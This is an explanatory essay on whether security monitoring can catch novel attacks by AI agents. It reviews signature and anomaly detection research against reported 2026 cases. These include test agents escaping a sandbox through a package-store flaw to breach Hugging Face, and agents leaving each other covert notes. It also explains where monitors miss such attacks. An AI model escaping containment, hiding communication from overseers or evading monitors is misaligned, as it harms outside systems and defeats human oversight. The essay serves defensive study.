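# Can Monitoring Catch Attacks Nobody Has Imagined? Unknown Threats and the Containment of AI Agents

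## The claim that monitoring catches only known attacks

Security monitoring records what a computer system does and raises an alert when the record meets some condition. Companies have long used it to detect intruders on their networks, and AI developers now also use it on their own systems to detect when a model under test acts outside the test. A common objection is that monitoring catches only the attacks its designers already know. If so, it offers little protection against an AI system that can work out a new attack for itself. The objection matters because developers now run tests in which the AI's whole task is to find and exploit security flaws.

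### An agent and a package store

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes AI agents as systems that combine an advanced model with access to tools, so that they can act on a user's behalf and carry out long sequences of steps without supervision. Suppose a developer tests how well such an agent can program by giving it a task on a virtual computer. The agent will need software libraries, which programmers normally download from public sites, but the developer does not want the agent on the internet. So the developer sets up an internal store of software packages, and a network rule lets the agent's machine reach only that store. The store itself can reach the internet to fetch packages it does not yet hold. OpenAI used this kind of arrangement, according to its 2026 publication *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*.

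The virtual computer is a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent's code runs during training or testing. Containment means keeping the agent's effects inside a chosen boundary, by any mix of barriers, monitoring and shutdown. The network rule in the example is a barrier, which works whether or not anyone is watching. A monitor might record every connection the store makes and raise an alert when the store contacts an address that is not a package site. An engineer or an automatic switch then ends the run. Containment is monitoring-based if the agent stays inside the boundary only because an alert leads to a stop in time.

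Such containment can fail in several places. The monitor may not observe the server that matters, which is a failure of coverage (the share of the systems, channels and runs in an environment that a monitor observes). The alert may go unread, or someone may read it and decide it is harmless. The objection about known attacks concerns a different failure, in which a new attack produces no record that meets any of the monitor's conditions.

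The debate intensified in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in the package store and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the break-in took place from July 11 to 13, and the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public.

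### Four grades of novelty

People use "unknown attack" for at least four cases that have little in common: a variant of a known exploit, a new flaw exploited with a known technique, a new combination of known techniques, and an unknown class of attack.

An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a software flaw. Suppose the store's software has a flaw that its maker announced and fixed last year, but the developer never installed the fix. The monitor has a signature, a rule that matches the traces of the published exploit. The agent writes the exploit differently, and the signature misses it. This variant looks new but uses a known flaw, and the developer can stop it with little work by installing the fix or rewriting the rule to cover every use of the flaw.

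Defense is harder when the agent finds a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. Exploiting such a flaw is called a zero-day. There is no patch to install, and nobody can write a signature for a flaw that nobody has seen. But the agent still has to use the flaw to do something. If it makes the store send requests to the internet on its behalf, it is using an old attack technique, meaning a general way of reaching an attacker's aim that does not depend on a particular flaw. This technique leaves a trace in the store's egress (the traffic that leaves an environment, and the routes by which it can leave), because the store contacts an address it does not need to contact. A monitor on egress can catch that without any knowledge of the flaw, and a rule that limits the store to a short list of package sites may prevent it.

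An attack can be new because it combines known techniques. For example, someone might leave a password inside a package, the password might open an account with slightly too many permissions, and those permissions might expose a minor fault in the store. A reviewer who looks at each item separately may rate them all as low risk, even though together they give an agent a way out. OpenAI concluded from the July breach that agents can join vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions into attack paths that a defender will not see by assessing one weakness at a time. Fixing any one weakness breaks the path, but somebody has to see the path to know that the fix is urgent. A monitor has a similar difficulty, since each step may look routine and only the sequence is suspicious.

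An unknown attack class is a technique or channel missing from the defenders' threat model, which states what they are protecting, from whom, and how an attacker could reach it. Suppose the developer's threat model covers only the danger of an agent reaching the internet, and two agents in separate tests start leaving each other notes in the package store. They have exploited no flaw that could be patched and sent nothing outside that a monitor on outgoing traffic could report. The developer could have closed the channel by denying agents permission to write to the store, even if nobody had thought of notes. Anomaly detection, which raises an alert when behaviour departs from a learned model of normal behaviour, might also have caught the unusual traffic. OpenAI's agents built a message board like this in the weeks before the breach, at first using credentials the company had issued to them.

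An attack class can be unknown to one developer and familiar to others. Security engineers have known for decades that programs with shared storage can pass messages through it, so the note-leaving agents surprised this developer but not the field. A better list of known attacks would have helped here, but it wouldn't help against a technique that nobody has described. The two situations are easy to confuse when people talk about attacks that "nobody imagined".

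Some failures don't involve a new attack. If an engineer forgets to switch on the network rule, the agent can leave without attacking anything. David Sancho of the security company TrendAI compares two incidents in Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*. OpenAI's model reportedly exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, whereas models from Anthropic, another AI developer, appear to have reached outside systems because of a misconfigured test environment. He treats these as different classes of failure, though he thinks both call for tighter control over what a model can reach.

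### The argument in premises

The case against monitoring-based containment runs as follows.

1. A monitor reports only what its designers specified or what it learned from past data.
2. A capable agent can find attack classes that nobody listed.
3. Containment depends on the monitor.
4. So containment fails against those attack classes.

The premise that monitors report only what has been specified is true of all monitors in a loose sense, since someone wrote each condition or a program learned it from data. But the conclusion follows only if those conditions describe attacks, and they need not. A designer can specify "Raise an alert if the store contacts any address outside this list" without describing any attack. That condition would detect a zero-day, a chain of small weaknesses, or a technique without a name, provided that the attack ends in such a contact and the monitor can observe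 it. The argument therefore needs another premise, that the new attack produces no event that meets any existing condition. This is true of the notes in the package store, but not of every unknown attack class.

Alerts from existing monitors on attacks their designers did not have in mind would be evidence against the premise that monitors catch only known attacks. The cleanest test would keep one attack class secret from the designers, run it against their monitor, and publish both the detection rate (the share of attacks that raise an alert) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless events that do). The false-positive rate is necessary because a monitor that flags everything detects every attack. Real incidents are weaker evidence, since nobody controlled what the designers knew, but OpenAI's technical report contains two relevant alerts. On June 27 a tool flagged a port sweep,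 a scan for services that accept connections, inside the research environment, and on July 19 a tool flagged unusual calls related to account identities. Neither alert required knowledge of the new flaws that the agents had found. But after the June alert the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and the July alert came after the damage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The incident therefore counts against the idea that monitors cannot detect new attacks, but it does not support relying on monitoring for containment.

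The premise about unlisted attack classes would lose support if investigators kept finding that escaped agents had used only familiar techniques. Jen Waltz, a security consultant, reads the July breach that way in TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*: "AI didn't invent a new class of attack", she says, but executed old ones before people noticed or stopped it. SC Media's *Seven controls enterprise teams need in place* stresses instead that OpenAI appears to have had serious controls, which were not sufficient for an agent that could find paths the designers had not anticipated. These readings are compatible, because a path can surprise its designers even when every technique along it is well known, but the premise as worded requires more than a surprising path. One could test it directly by asking independent reviewers to list the possible routes out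 of an environment before a run, then comparing their list with what the agents do. A complete list would refute the premise for that environment and that generation of agents, but would provide little evidence about the next generation.

The premise that containment depends on the monitor is false wherever a barrier holds on its own. If the developer copies the needed packages into the sandbox beforehand and gives the machine no network connection, the agent stays off the network whether or not an alert fires. Barriers that survive long and determined attempts by capable agents would therefore be evidence against the premise. It is also doubtful how well the premise describes OpenAI's environment. Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, told TechTarget that he saw "a sandbox with a hole, and a system that appears to have been unmonitored". "Unmonitored" goes too far, given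 the alerts in June and July, but he has a point about the design, since OpenAI relied on the barrier first and the monitor mattered only once the barrier had failed. The argument is best read as a claim about what happens after the barrier fails.

### Where people stand

One response is to put barriers first. In *What went wrong*, Gold (2026) reports that Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants companies to isolate test models more aggressively, even if engineers have to fly to a data centre and plug into the network there. She also wants companies to keep a manual means of cutting off a model's network access. Sai Molige, who manages threat hunting at the security company Forescout, argues in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that organisations should assume a capable agent will discover every reachable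 path that advances its objective, and that networks should therefore deny access by default. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, argues in SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* that testing may uncover vulnerabilities but cannot show that none exist, so the architecture has to prevent harm whatever the agent believes about its surroundings.

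The case for putting barriers first is that every detector misses something, but an attacker can't use a route that doesn't exist. Molige and Varadarajan both work for companies that sell security products, so their advice calls for some caution, though it is conventional. Besides barriers, Molige asks for records that connect activity across systems and for rehearsed shutdowns.

A barrier can fail without anyone noticing. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, published in December, Ritika Verma (2026), an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, argues that the laboratories moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. In her view, a loss of control that goes undetected cannot be contained. In an earlier report, *AI Loss of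 Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system has departed so far from its authorised constraints that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. They expect this to happen gradually, so they think early detection leaves time to intervene. They propose seven indicators, including deception, self-preserving behaviour and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. Because these describe conduct rather than methods of attack, a monitor built on them would not have to know a particular exploit, although someone still had to choose the indicators in advance.

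Anthropic's experience supports Verma, because the company took months to notice that a barrier was missing. Its models had broken into outside organisations during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that the breaches went back as far as April and that Anthropic discovered them only when it audited its tests after OpenAI's disclosure in July.

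The same case also supports the more modest claim that correctly configured controls would have been enough to prevent some of the breaches. Dan Lahav is chief executive of Irregular, an Israeli company that oversaw security tests for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google in which models reached real systems. He told Bloomberg that his company had not set up the isolation guards as intended, and he blamed this configuration, not models subverting safeguards. Bloomberg also cites unnamed cybersecurity experts, who say more cautiously that correct configuration "may have" prevented some of the breaches. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), Aviv Nahum, chief executive of Above Security, likewise calls the incidents preventable mistakes. This is hard to dispute for tests in which the barrier was missing, although Lahav has given few technical details. It is much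 less convincing for the Hugging Face breach, where the agents got past working network controls through a flaw unknown to both OpenAI and the software's maker. And, as Verma argues, a company that wants correct configuration needs some way of finding out that its configuration is wrong.

Ajeya Cotra doubts that security controls can be enough. She works at METR, which evaluates AI models, and took part in an independent investigation of the July breach. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls focusing solely on securing test environments a "losing battle". Developers can harden their sandboxes, she says, but agents will be much more capable in six months, and agents with the same motivations will search hard for holes. She proposes producing models that are not motivated to cheat on tests, with minimum standards that bind all developers. OpenAI partly agrees,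 since its response to the breach includes stricter alignment requirements (alignment means making a model pursue what its developers intend), more isolated sandboxes and more monitoring.

Cotra's forecast assumes that attack will improve faster than defence. She may be right, but defenders can use capable models too, and OpenAI has already used its own models to search its infrastructure for vulnerabilities. Her argument is also weaker for routes that the developer has removed than for those it has only guarded. However, a useful test often needs some access, as the package store shows, and the developer must then guard that access.

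Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published before the July breach, takes a more relaxed view. It argues that many of the techniques people use to supervise one another will also work on AI agents, and that some will work better. It concedes that some organisations will supervise badly and that everyone will have to learn by trial and error. Learning this way requires someone to notice the errors, and Anthropic took months to notice errors in its own tests.

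## Rules written from known attacks, and the new attacks they still catch

Engineers usually write signatures from attacks that have already happened, but in tests, old signatures still catch some new attacks, though they miss most of them. The objection that monitors catch only known attacks applies most directly to signatures, and researchers often state it as fact. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, write that there is "almost no defense" against a zero-day attack, partly because antivirus products cannot detect one by scanning for signatures. *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), a survey of systems that detect attacks in network traffic, lists the inability to detect unknown attacks among the weaknesses of signatures.

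### From an attack to an alert

Suricata and Snort are widely used programs that compare network traffic with a set of rules. People usually start writing a new rule from a recording of malicious traffic. On 3 December 2025, for example, researchers disclosed React2Shell, a flaw in common web software that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. According to *RuleAutoPilot* (Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026), nobody had reported an attack at that point, but within five days observers saw intruders active on vulnerable machines. Meanwhile, defenders shared a recording of the exploit traffic, along with Suricata and Snort rules derived from it.

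An engineer searches such a recording for a feature that the attack needs and that harmless traffic rarely has, then writes a rule specifying where the sensor should look and what it should match. One published rule applies to DNS queries (a computer's requests for the address behind a domain name) that leave the monitored network. It matches any query for a domain that a certain piece of malware used to receive instructions. The rest of the rule gives the person reading the alert a message naming the malware, an identification number, a category and a severity.

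The rule needs testing before anyone relies on it. Rehman and colleagues built a system in which a language model writes the rules, and the system accepts a rule only if it passes three checks. Suricata must be able to load the rule, the rule must raise an alert on the traffic it was written from, and it must raise no alerts on a collection of harmless traffic. None of these checks measures whether the rule will catch the next version of the attack.

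Once the rule is in use, the sensor checks passing traffic against its conditions and raises an alert when all of them hold. The alert gives the time, the addresses involved and the rule's message, so an analyst can see which known threat the traffic resembles. But the sensor can only check what it can read. Encryption hides the contents of a web request, though the server's name usually stays visible as the connection opens. Rehman and colleagues found that 64% of the 13,645 rules published over two years by Emerging Threats Open, a free collection, inspect unencrypted traffic.

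### A rule for one exploit and a rule for a technique

How much a rule can catch depends on what it matches. *How It's Made* (Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi, 2026) compares two rules for detecting the use of phpinfo, a function in the web language PHP that displays a server's configuration. An attacker can use it to learn what software is installed. The weaker rule matches requests for a page named after the function. It misses the function on a page with another name, and it raises an alert even when the server refuses the request. The better rule matches the title of the page the server returns, regardless of how the attacker requested it. On a score that combines missed attacks and false alerts, where 1 is perfect, the weaker rule reached 0.56 and the better rule reached 1.

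Other rules count events and ignore their content. One rule in Emerging Threats Open raises an alert when a single internal machine opens at least 70 connections to port 135 within 60 seconds (a port is a numbered entry point for a service on a computer). A similar rule can detect a scan of many ports on one machine by counting the ports. These rules need no information about the flaw the attacker is looking for, because scanning comes before the exploit and looks much the same whatever follows. The port sweep that a tool flagged at OpenAI in June was a scan of this kind.

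Engineers who want rules for techniques can start from ATT&CK, a catalogue published by the US non-profit MITRE. It sorts attackers' actions into tactics, which are aims such as getting into a network, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims, such as "Active Scanning" and "Exploit Public-Facing Application". For each technique, an engineer can work out what trace it would leave on the monitored network and write a rule to detect that trace.

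A rule labelled with an attack technique may still catch only a few forms of it. Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, studied the rules of a commercial security operations centre, a team that monitors other organisations' networks. The centre had linked its rules to ATT&CK techniques, except for about 26% that fitted no single technique clearly. Nine of the rules for attacks on public-facing applications concerned one famous flaw in the logging software Log4j. Another rule, for break-ins to the web software ColdFusion, matched only one of several page addresses that an attacker could use. A team may therefore have rules for every technique in ATT&CK and still miss most ways of carrying one out. ATT&CK also catalogues what attackers have already done, so it offers no starting point for writing rules against a technique that nobody has described.

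Broad rules cause more false alarms. Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues found that rules matching a generalised feature created significantly more unnecessary work for analysts.

Their data also show that old rules still detect attacks. Over 390 days, the centre's rules raised about 30 million alerts at two customers, and analysts confirmed 42 incidents. Ten of these set off only rules that nobody had updated for more than two years. One such rule, written in 2014 to describe how the Zeus malware generates domain names, caught an infection by different malware that generated names in a similar way. New rules mattered too, since four incidents set off only rules at most a week old. The centre believes it missed no incident within the scope of its monitoring, but nobody checked this independently, so a detection rate cannot be calculated from the 42 incidents.

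### Testing old rules on newer attacks

Measuring a detection rate requires attacks that the tester controls. In *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, Holm (2014) tested the common claim that signatures cannot detect zero-day attacks, which nobody had validated. Holm ran 356 severe attacks against Snort, loaded with an old official rule set. The rule writers had presumably never seen 183 of the attacks, which were newer than the rules, but could have known the other 173. Snort detected a mean of 17% of the newer attacks and 54% of the older ones.

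The newer attacks that raised alerts resembled known attacks in some way. Some requested files or commands that the rules already treated as sensitive, and some interacted with a login mechanism. Others contained long runs of instructions that do nothing, which attackers use as padding around their code. Attackers also reuse payloads, the code an exploit delivers once it works, so a rule for an old payload can catch a new exploit.

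Some of these matches would be of little use in practice. Holm examined how prone the matching rules were to false alarms and how easily an attacker could evade them, and conservatively estimated that Snort detects 8.2% of new attacks, or about one in twelve. This is the better figure for an AI agent with reason to avoid notice, since it may leave out the padding and the familiar payload. Snort also detected only 54% of the older attacks, which its rules could have covered, so novelty explains only part of the misses.

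Researchers later ran a larger test in the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range, a network for practice attacks. They took 267 exploits from Metasploit, a public toolkit of ready-made attacks, and varied the targets and payloads to produce 1,143 test cases. They replayed the traffic to Snort with twelve rule sets released between 2011 and 2019, and counted only the highest-priority alerts. In their default configuration, the rule sets from Emerging Threats detected 39% of the attempts and those from Sourcefire, the company that developed Snort, detected 31%. The rules were about 12 percentage points more likely to detect an exploit that had been public before they came out, compared with 37 points in Holm's test.

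Both suppliers also ship many rules switched off. With every rule switched on, detection rose to 87% for Emerging Threats and 74% for Sourcefire. These figures overstate how well the rules detect attacks. Some of the extra Emerging Threats rules reacted to the browser identification the researchers happened to use, so they raised an alert on every browser attack regardless of its content. Switching on every rule also produced 255% more alerts on a sample of harmless traffic.

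In a message to Snort's mailing list, *Re: Zero day attack protection*, Esler (2013) says that Sourcefire's rule writers "quite often" found that an existing rule already covered a vulnerability they were examining, which they called "prior coverage". Esler worked for Sourcefire and gave no rate, so the message is evidence that this happens but not of how common it is.

A recent test has little bearing on new attacks, although it seems to support the strong claim. In *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026), the developers of a machine-learning detector replayed traffic from a 2011 botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to Suricata, which raised no alerts. They conclude that signature detection requires prior knowledge of the threat. But the botnet was about fifteen years old, and the developers could not tell whether rules for it had been retired or had never existed. The result shows that rule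 sets can miss old attacks. The developers were also comparing Suricata with their own system.

Rules also miss many variants of known attacks, which should be the easiest new attacks to catch. In *How It's Made*, Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi asked 60 people, mostly students, to write Suricata rules from a few older recordings, then tested the rules on newer or rarer versions of the same behaviour. Averaged over all the tests, the participants' rules caught 59% of the malicious samples, and those of three experienced engineers caught 65%. The participants' average includes an easy warm-up exercise. In the three main scenarios, their rules caught between 37% and 52%. Most participants did not improve their rules once they had passed the tests they could see. The experiment suggests that an engineer's supply of examples matters more than experience, although three experts are too few to settle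 that.

### How long zero-day attacks stayed hidden

Defenders usually can't write a new rule for a zero-day until somebody discovers the attack. Bilge and Dumitras measured how long discovery took between 2008 and 2011, using data from the security company Symantec. One data set recorded the programs that customers had downloaded on 11 million computers, including those not yet known to be malicious. Another recorded the threats that Symantec's antivirus software later detected. The researchers took flaws that had since become public, identified malicious files that exploited them, and looked up when those files first appeared on a customer's computer. If a file appeared before the flaw was public, they had found a zero-day attack.

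They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited in this way, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, with a median of 8 months and a mean of 312 days. In a later summary, *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) advise treating these durations as lower bounds, since some attacks may have begun before the earliest data. They add that 15 of the 18 flaws were used in attacks on fewer than 1,000 of the computers. Attacks on so few targets give defenders few chances to obtain a sample.

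These are historical figures from a small sample. The method could find only flaws that eventually became public and that Symantec could link to a malicious program, and each year it missed an average of eight zero-days that the company's analysts already knew about. It also measured the time until the flaw was publicly disclosed, and a victim might have noticed the intrusion earlier by other means. In the React2Shell case, disclosure came first and reported attacks followed within days, so it doesn't show how long attackers now keep a flaw to themselves. An attacker also doesn't need months to do harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over three days in July 2026.

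Automation can shorten the time from a recording to a rule. Rehman and colleagues tested their system on 1,296 recordings of malware traffic and measured how closely its alerts matched those of rules written by experts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their checks and automatic repairs raised the score from 0.443 to 0.539. But the system cannot start until someone has recorded the attack. Its designers also exclude from their scope attackers who study the rules and adapt, as a capable agent might, especially when anyone can download the rules.

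### Which new attacks rules can reach

Rules written from known attacks can catch variants and attacks on new flaws, because a rule matches part of an attack and a new attack may contain old parts. Engineers can make a rule more likely to catch variants by matching what every version must do, as the better phpinfo rule does. Even so, Cisco, which now maintains Snort, concedes in its *Detecting Zero-days with SnortML White Paper* that signatures may miss unknown variants of known flaws. Cisco uses the point to promote a machine-learning addition to Snort.

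Whether an old rule catches an attack on a new flaw depends on what the attacker does before and after exploiting it. If the agent in the package store scans the internal network first, a counting rule may catch the scan even though the flaw is unknown. If the agent goes straight to the flaw and then sends ordinary-looking requests, an old rule may have nothing to match. On Holm's figures, an operator relying on rules alone should expect no alert for 83% of attacks newer than the rule set, and no dependable alert for about 92%.

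Rules have several chances to catch a new combination of known techniques, because each step may match a rule of its own. Rules can also detect a sequence of steps. In Suricata, one rule can set a marker when it matches, and a second can raise an alert only if the marker is already set. But an engineer has to specify the sequence in advance, which isn't possible for a combination nobody has thought of.

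None of these tests withheld a whole class of attack from the people who wrote the rules. Holm and the Swedish researchers defined a new attack by its date, but an exploit can be newer than a rule set and still use a technique that is decades old. We therefore can't apply their detection rates to an unknown class of attack. When two agents use their authorized credentials to leave each other notes in a package store, each request resembles normal use. A rule could still match by accident, for instance because a note contained a suspicious command, but an operator has no basis for estimating how often that would happen.

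## Learning what is normal and reporting departures from it

A signature can be written only after someone has described the attack. Anomaly detection requires only a description of normal behaviour, so in principle it can flag an attack that nobody has described, such as agents leaving each other notes in a package store. In tests, it catches some new kinds of attack but misses many others. The share it misses depends heavily on what the detector measures and how closely the new attack resembles old ones.

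### From records to a score

Dorothy Denning set out the general method in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), which Communications of the ACM calls the seminal paper on the subject. A detection system records who did what to which file or program, and when. From these records it builds profiles of normal use, such as how often a user logs in or how much processor time a program takes. It then compares each new observation with the profile and raises an alert if the difference is too large. The method doesn't require knowing the monitored computer's weaknesses or the type of intrusion.

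One of the tests Denning proposed uses only the mean of past values and their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around the mean:

score = |x − μ| / σ

Here x is the new value, μ the mean and σ the standard deviation. Suppose the package store contacted 8, 12, 8 and 12 outside addresses in four ordinary hours, though a real profile would need far more data. The mean is 10, and every value lies 2 away from it, so the standard deviation is 2. If the operator sets the alert threshold at 3, an hour with 17 addresses scores 3.5 and raises an alert, even though nobody has specified what an attack on the store would look like. At most one in nine of the values used to build a profile can lie 3 or more standard deviations from their mean, whatever their distribution. If the data follow a bell curve, the proportion is about one in 370.

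The score can also lead the detector to miss an attack or report harmless activity. If an agent makes the store contact one forbidden address in an otherwise ordinary hour, the count rises from 10 to 11 and the score is only 0.5, so the detector misses the attack. If a popular library publishes an update and the store fetches files from 20 sites, the score is 5, so the detector reports the update. A different measurement, such as whether the store has contacted this address before, would catch the forbidden connection. The designers of an anomaly detector don't have to specify an attack, but they still have to choose what to measure.

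### Short sequences of system calls

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) describes a detector that monitors the order of a program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. The detector first watches the program run normally and records, for each call, which calls came one, two and three places later, or further ahead if the designer chooses. It then checks new runs for pairs of calls that are missing from this record.

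The paper's example compares a normal run of eight calls with a second run that differs only in the fourth call, where the program opens a file instead of mapping one into memory. This change produces four pairs that the normal run never contained, such as two file opens in a row. A run of L calls, checked k places ahead, contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs. With L = 8 and k = 3 that is 18 pairs, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

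The main experiment used sendmail, a program that delivers email. The researchers composed 112 messages to exercise as many normal variations as possible. These messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but the record built from them held only about 1,500 pairs, so the program's normal behaviour was much less varied than the researchers had expected. Three attacks on sendmail then produced mismatch rates between 0.3% and 4.2%, while further normal mail produced essentially no mismatches. The detector had no information about the attacks. But the researchers designed the normal mail themselves and set no alert threshold, so the experiment gives no false-positive rate for a working mail server.

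### Attacks that look normal and oddities that are harmless

Both designs assume that an attack looks unusual and that most unusual events are attacks.

Some attacks don't look unusual. Forrest and colleagues expected to miss an intruder who logs in with another user's password, because the programs the intruder runs behave as they always do. They also expected to miss an attacker who seizes a file just before a program restricts access to it, because the program continues normally. An attacker who knows that a detector is present can stay close to normal behaviour. Whether an attack stands out also depends on what is measured. An intruder with a stolen password may leave the system calls unchanged but log in at a strange hour, which a profile of the kind Denning proposed would show.

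Unusual events are not necessarily attacks, either. When Forrest and colleagues set up two email accounts that kept forwarding the same message to each other, the mismatch rate was 1.8%, six times the rate for the least visible real attack. A threshold low enough to catch that attack would also have reported the forwarding loop. Modern software can pose a worse problem. Danfeng Yao, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Communications of the ACM that for some programs, her team found that normal sequences of calls differed more from each other than from the attack sequences. Because attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can leave analysts with mostly false alarms.

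In *Statistical foundations of audit trail analysis for the detection of computer misuse*, Helman and Liepins (1993) modelled normal use and misuse as two random processes and proved that a detector's accuracy is limited by how much the probabilities of events differ between them. If every kind of event is equally likely under both, any detector flags harmless events at the same rate as attacks. A better learning algorithm can't overcome this limit, but a better choice of what to measure may.

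### Sommer and Paxson's objection

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), the network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators rarely used anomaly detection after two decades of research, when machine learning had done so well elsewhere. Their main answer was that machine learning is better at finding activity similar to its training examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, then classifies a new message by which it resembles more. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal traffic and must treat everything else as suspicious. That works if the examples cover all normal behaviour, but network traffic varies too much for anyone to collect a complete set.

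Sommer and Paxson also described practical difficulties. A wrong book recommendation does a shop's website little harm, but an analyst has to spend time on each false alarm. An alert may show that traffic is unusual but not what the unusual traffic means, and researchers have few realistic recordings of traffic on which to test detectors. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to pick a narrow task, have a clear idea of the threat, and understand why a detector works, but they did not conclude that machine learning was useless for security.

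Yao and her colleagues later showed how much a narrow task can help. They sorted the behaviour of a single program into clusters and compared each new run only with runs in its own cluster. Yao reported a false-positive rate below 0.01% in tests with three types of real attack and four kinds of artificial anomaly. The study applies Sommer and Paxson's advice more than it refutes their argument, because a single program's behaviour varies far less than a network's.

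Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, answer the argument more directly. An ordinary classifier learns what harmless traffic and known attacks each look like, and a new attack may resemble neither. Their system also trains on known attacks, but only to learn more precisely what harmless traffic looks like. It learns to map harmless connections close together and known attacks far away from them. It then flags any connection that is far from the harmless group, so it can flag a new attack that doesn't resemble a known one.

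### Experiments that withhold attacks from training

A fair way to test these claims is to train a detector without some attacks and then run those attacks against it. Liao and Vemuri (2002), in *Anomaly Detection Combined with Signature Verification*, did this with recordings from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Their system first checked whether a running program exactly matched one of 19 known malicious examples. If not, it compared the program with 606 normal ones and raised an alert if even the most similar were too different. It caught all 16 known attacks and 6 of the 8 new ones, with 31 false alarms among 5,285 normal programs, a false-positive rate of 0.59%. The anomaly detector could have caught the same attacks without the signature check.

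The detector caught six of the eight new attacks, or 75%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 97%. The interval for the known attacks runs from about 79% to 100%, so the two overlap. If novelty made no difference and two of the 24 attacks escaped at random, both would be among the eight new ones about 10% of the time (28 of the 276 possible pairs). The experiment is therefore not even convincing evidence that new attacks are harder to catch. The cases also weren't independent, because both misses were instances of the same attack, which opened a connection every four seconds until the victim's machine could start no more programs. Each program matched a normal one exactly. Only the number of connections was unusual, and this detector did not measure it.

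*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) reports a much larger test. The paper is a preprint by a single researcher, but it includes repeated runs and a second data set. Zaro took recorded network traffic containing six families of attack, trained detectors on harmless traffic and five of the families, and tested them on the sixth. Zaro set each detector's threshold to flag about 1% of harmless connections. Four detectors trained this way caught at least 99.9% of attack connections from known families. On withheld families, their average detection rates were 76.2%, 40.2%, 25.8% and 22.8%.

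The table gives detection rates for the four attack families with the most data. The random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees, while the convolutional network and the transformer are neural networks. These four models learned from harmless traffic and other attacks. The isolation forest and the autoencoder learned only from harmless traffic, as in Denning's method.

| Withheld family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
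|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding from many machines | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Other denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| Port scans | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% | 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |

The pattern largely fits Sommer and Paxson's argument. All four detectors that had learned from attacks caught the floods from many machines, probably because the training data still contained similar attacks from single machines. The training data had nothing as similar to password guessing, and three of the four caught almost none of it. The two detectors trained only on harmless traffic did worst, with average detection rates of 10.5% and 4.6% across all six families. To stay within the 1% limit, they could flag an attack only if it looked stranger than almost all harmless traffic, which itself includes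 many strange connections.

Chance also affected the results. In one of five runs, the transformer caught 88.2% of the traffic from a withheld family of botnet attacks, and in the other four it caught none, although the runs differed only in the random choices made in training and in sampling the data. On the second data set, the random forest averaged 83.3% and XGBoost 71.0%, but the convolutional network still caught only 28.5%.

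Zaro originally meant to imitate new attacks by slightly altering known ones. The detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of attacks under the strongest realistic alterations, but this is almost no evidence of how well they would detect a new family of attacks. A vendor who tests a detector on variants of known attacks is testing it on the mildest form of novelty.

Wilkie and colleagues report much better results for their own system, but on only two withheld attacks. One was Heartbleed, which exploits a flaw that leaks a server's memory, and the other was SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a website's input. To catch 95% of each attack, their system had to flag 0.7% of harmless traffic for Heartbleed and 0.3% for SQL injection. The best detector trained on harmless traffic alone had to flag 12% on average. An ordinary neural classifier had to flag 99%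 to catch Heartbleed.

These figures are promising, but the SQL injection test was easy. Other web attacks remained in the training data, and even the ordinary classifier could catch 95% of the withheld attack while flagging only 0.6% of harmless traffic. Heartbleed is a harder case, but there is very little data on it. Zaro, who used a corrected version of the same recordings, left it out because only 11 examples remained. The false-positive rates also depend on a threshold chosen to catch 95% of the withheld attack, which an operator can't do for an unknown attack. Nobody has yet shown that the method works across Zaro's six families.

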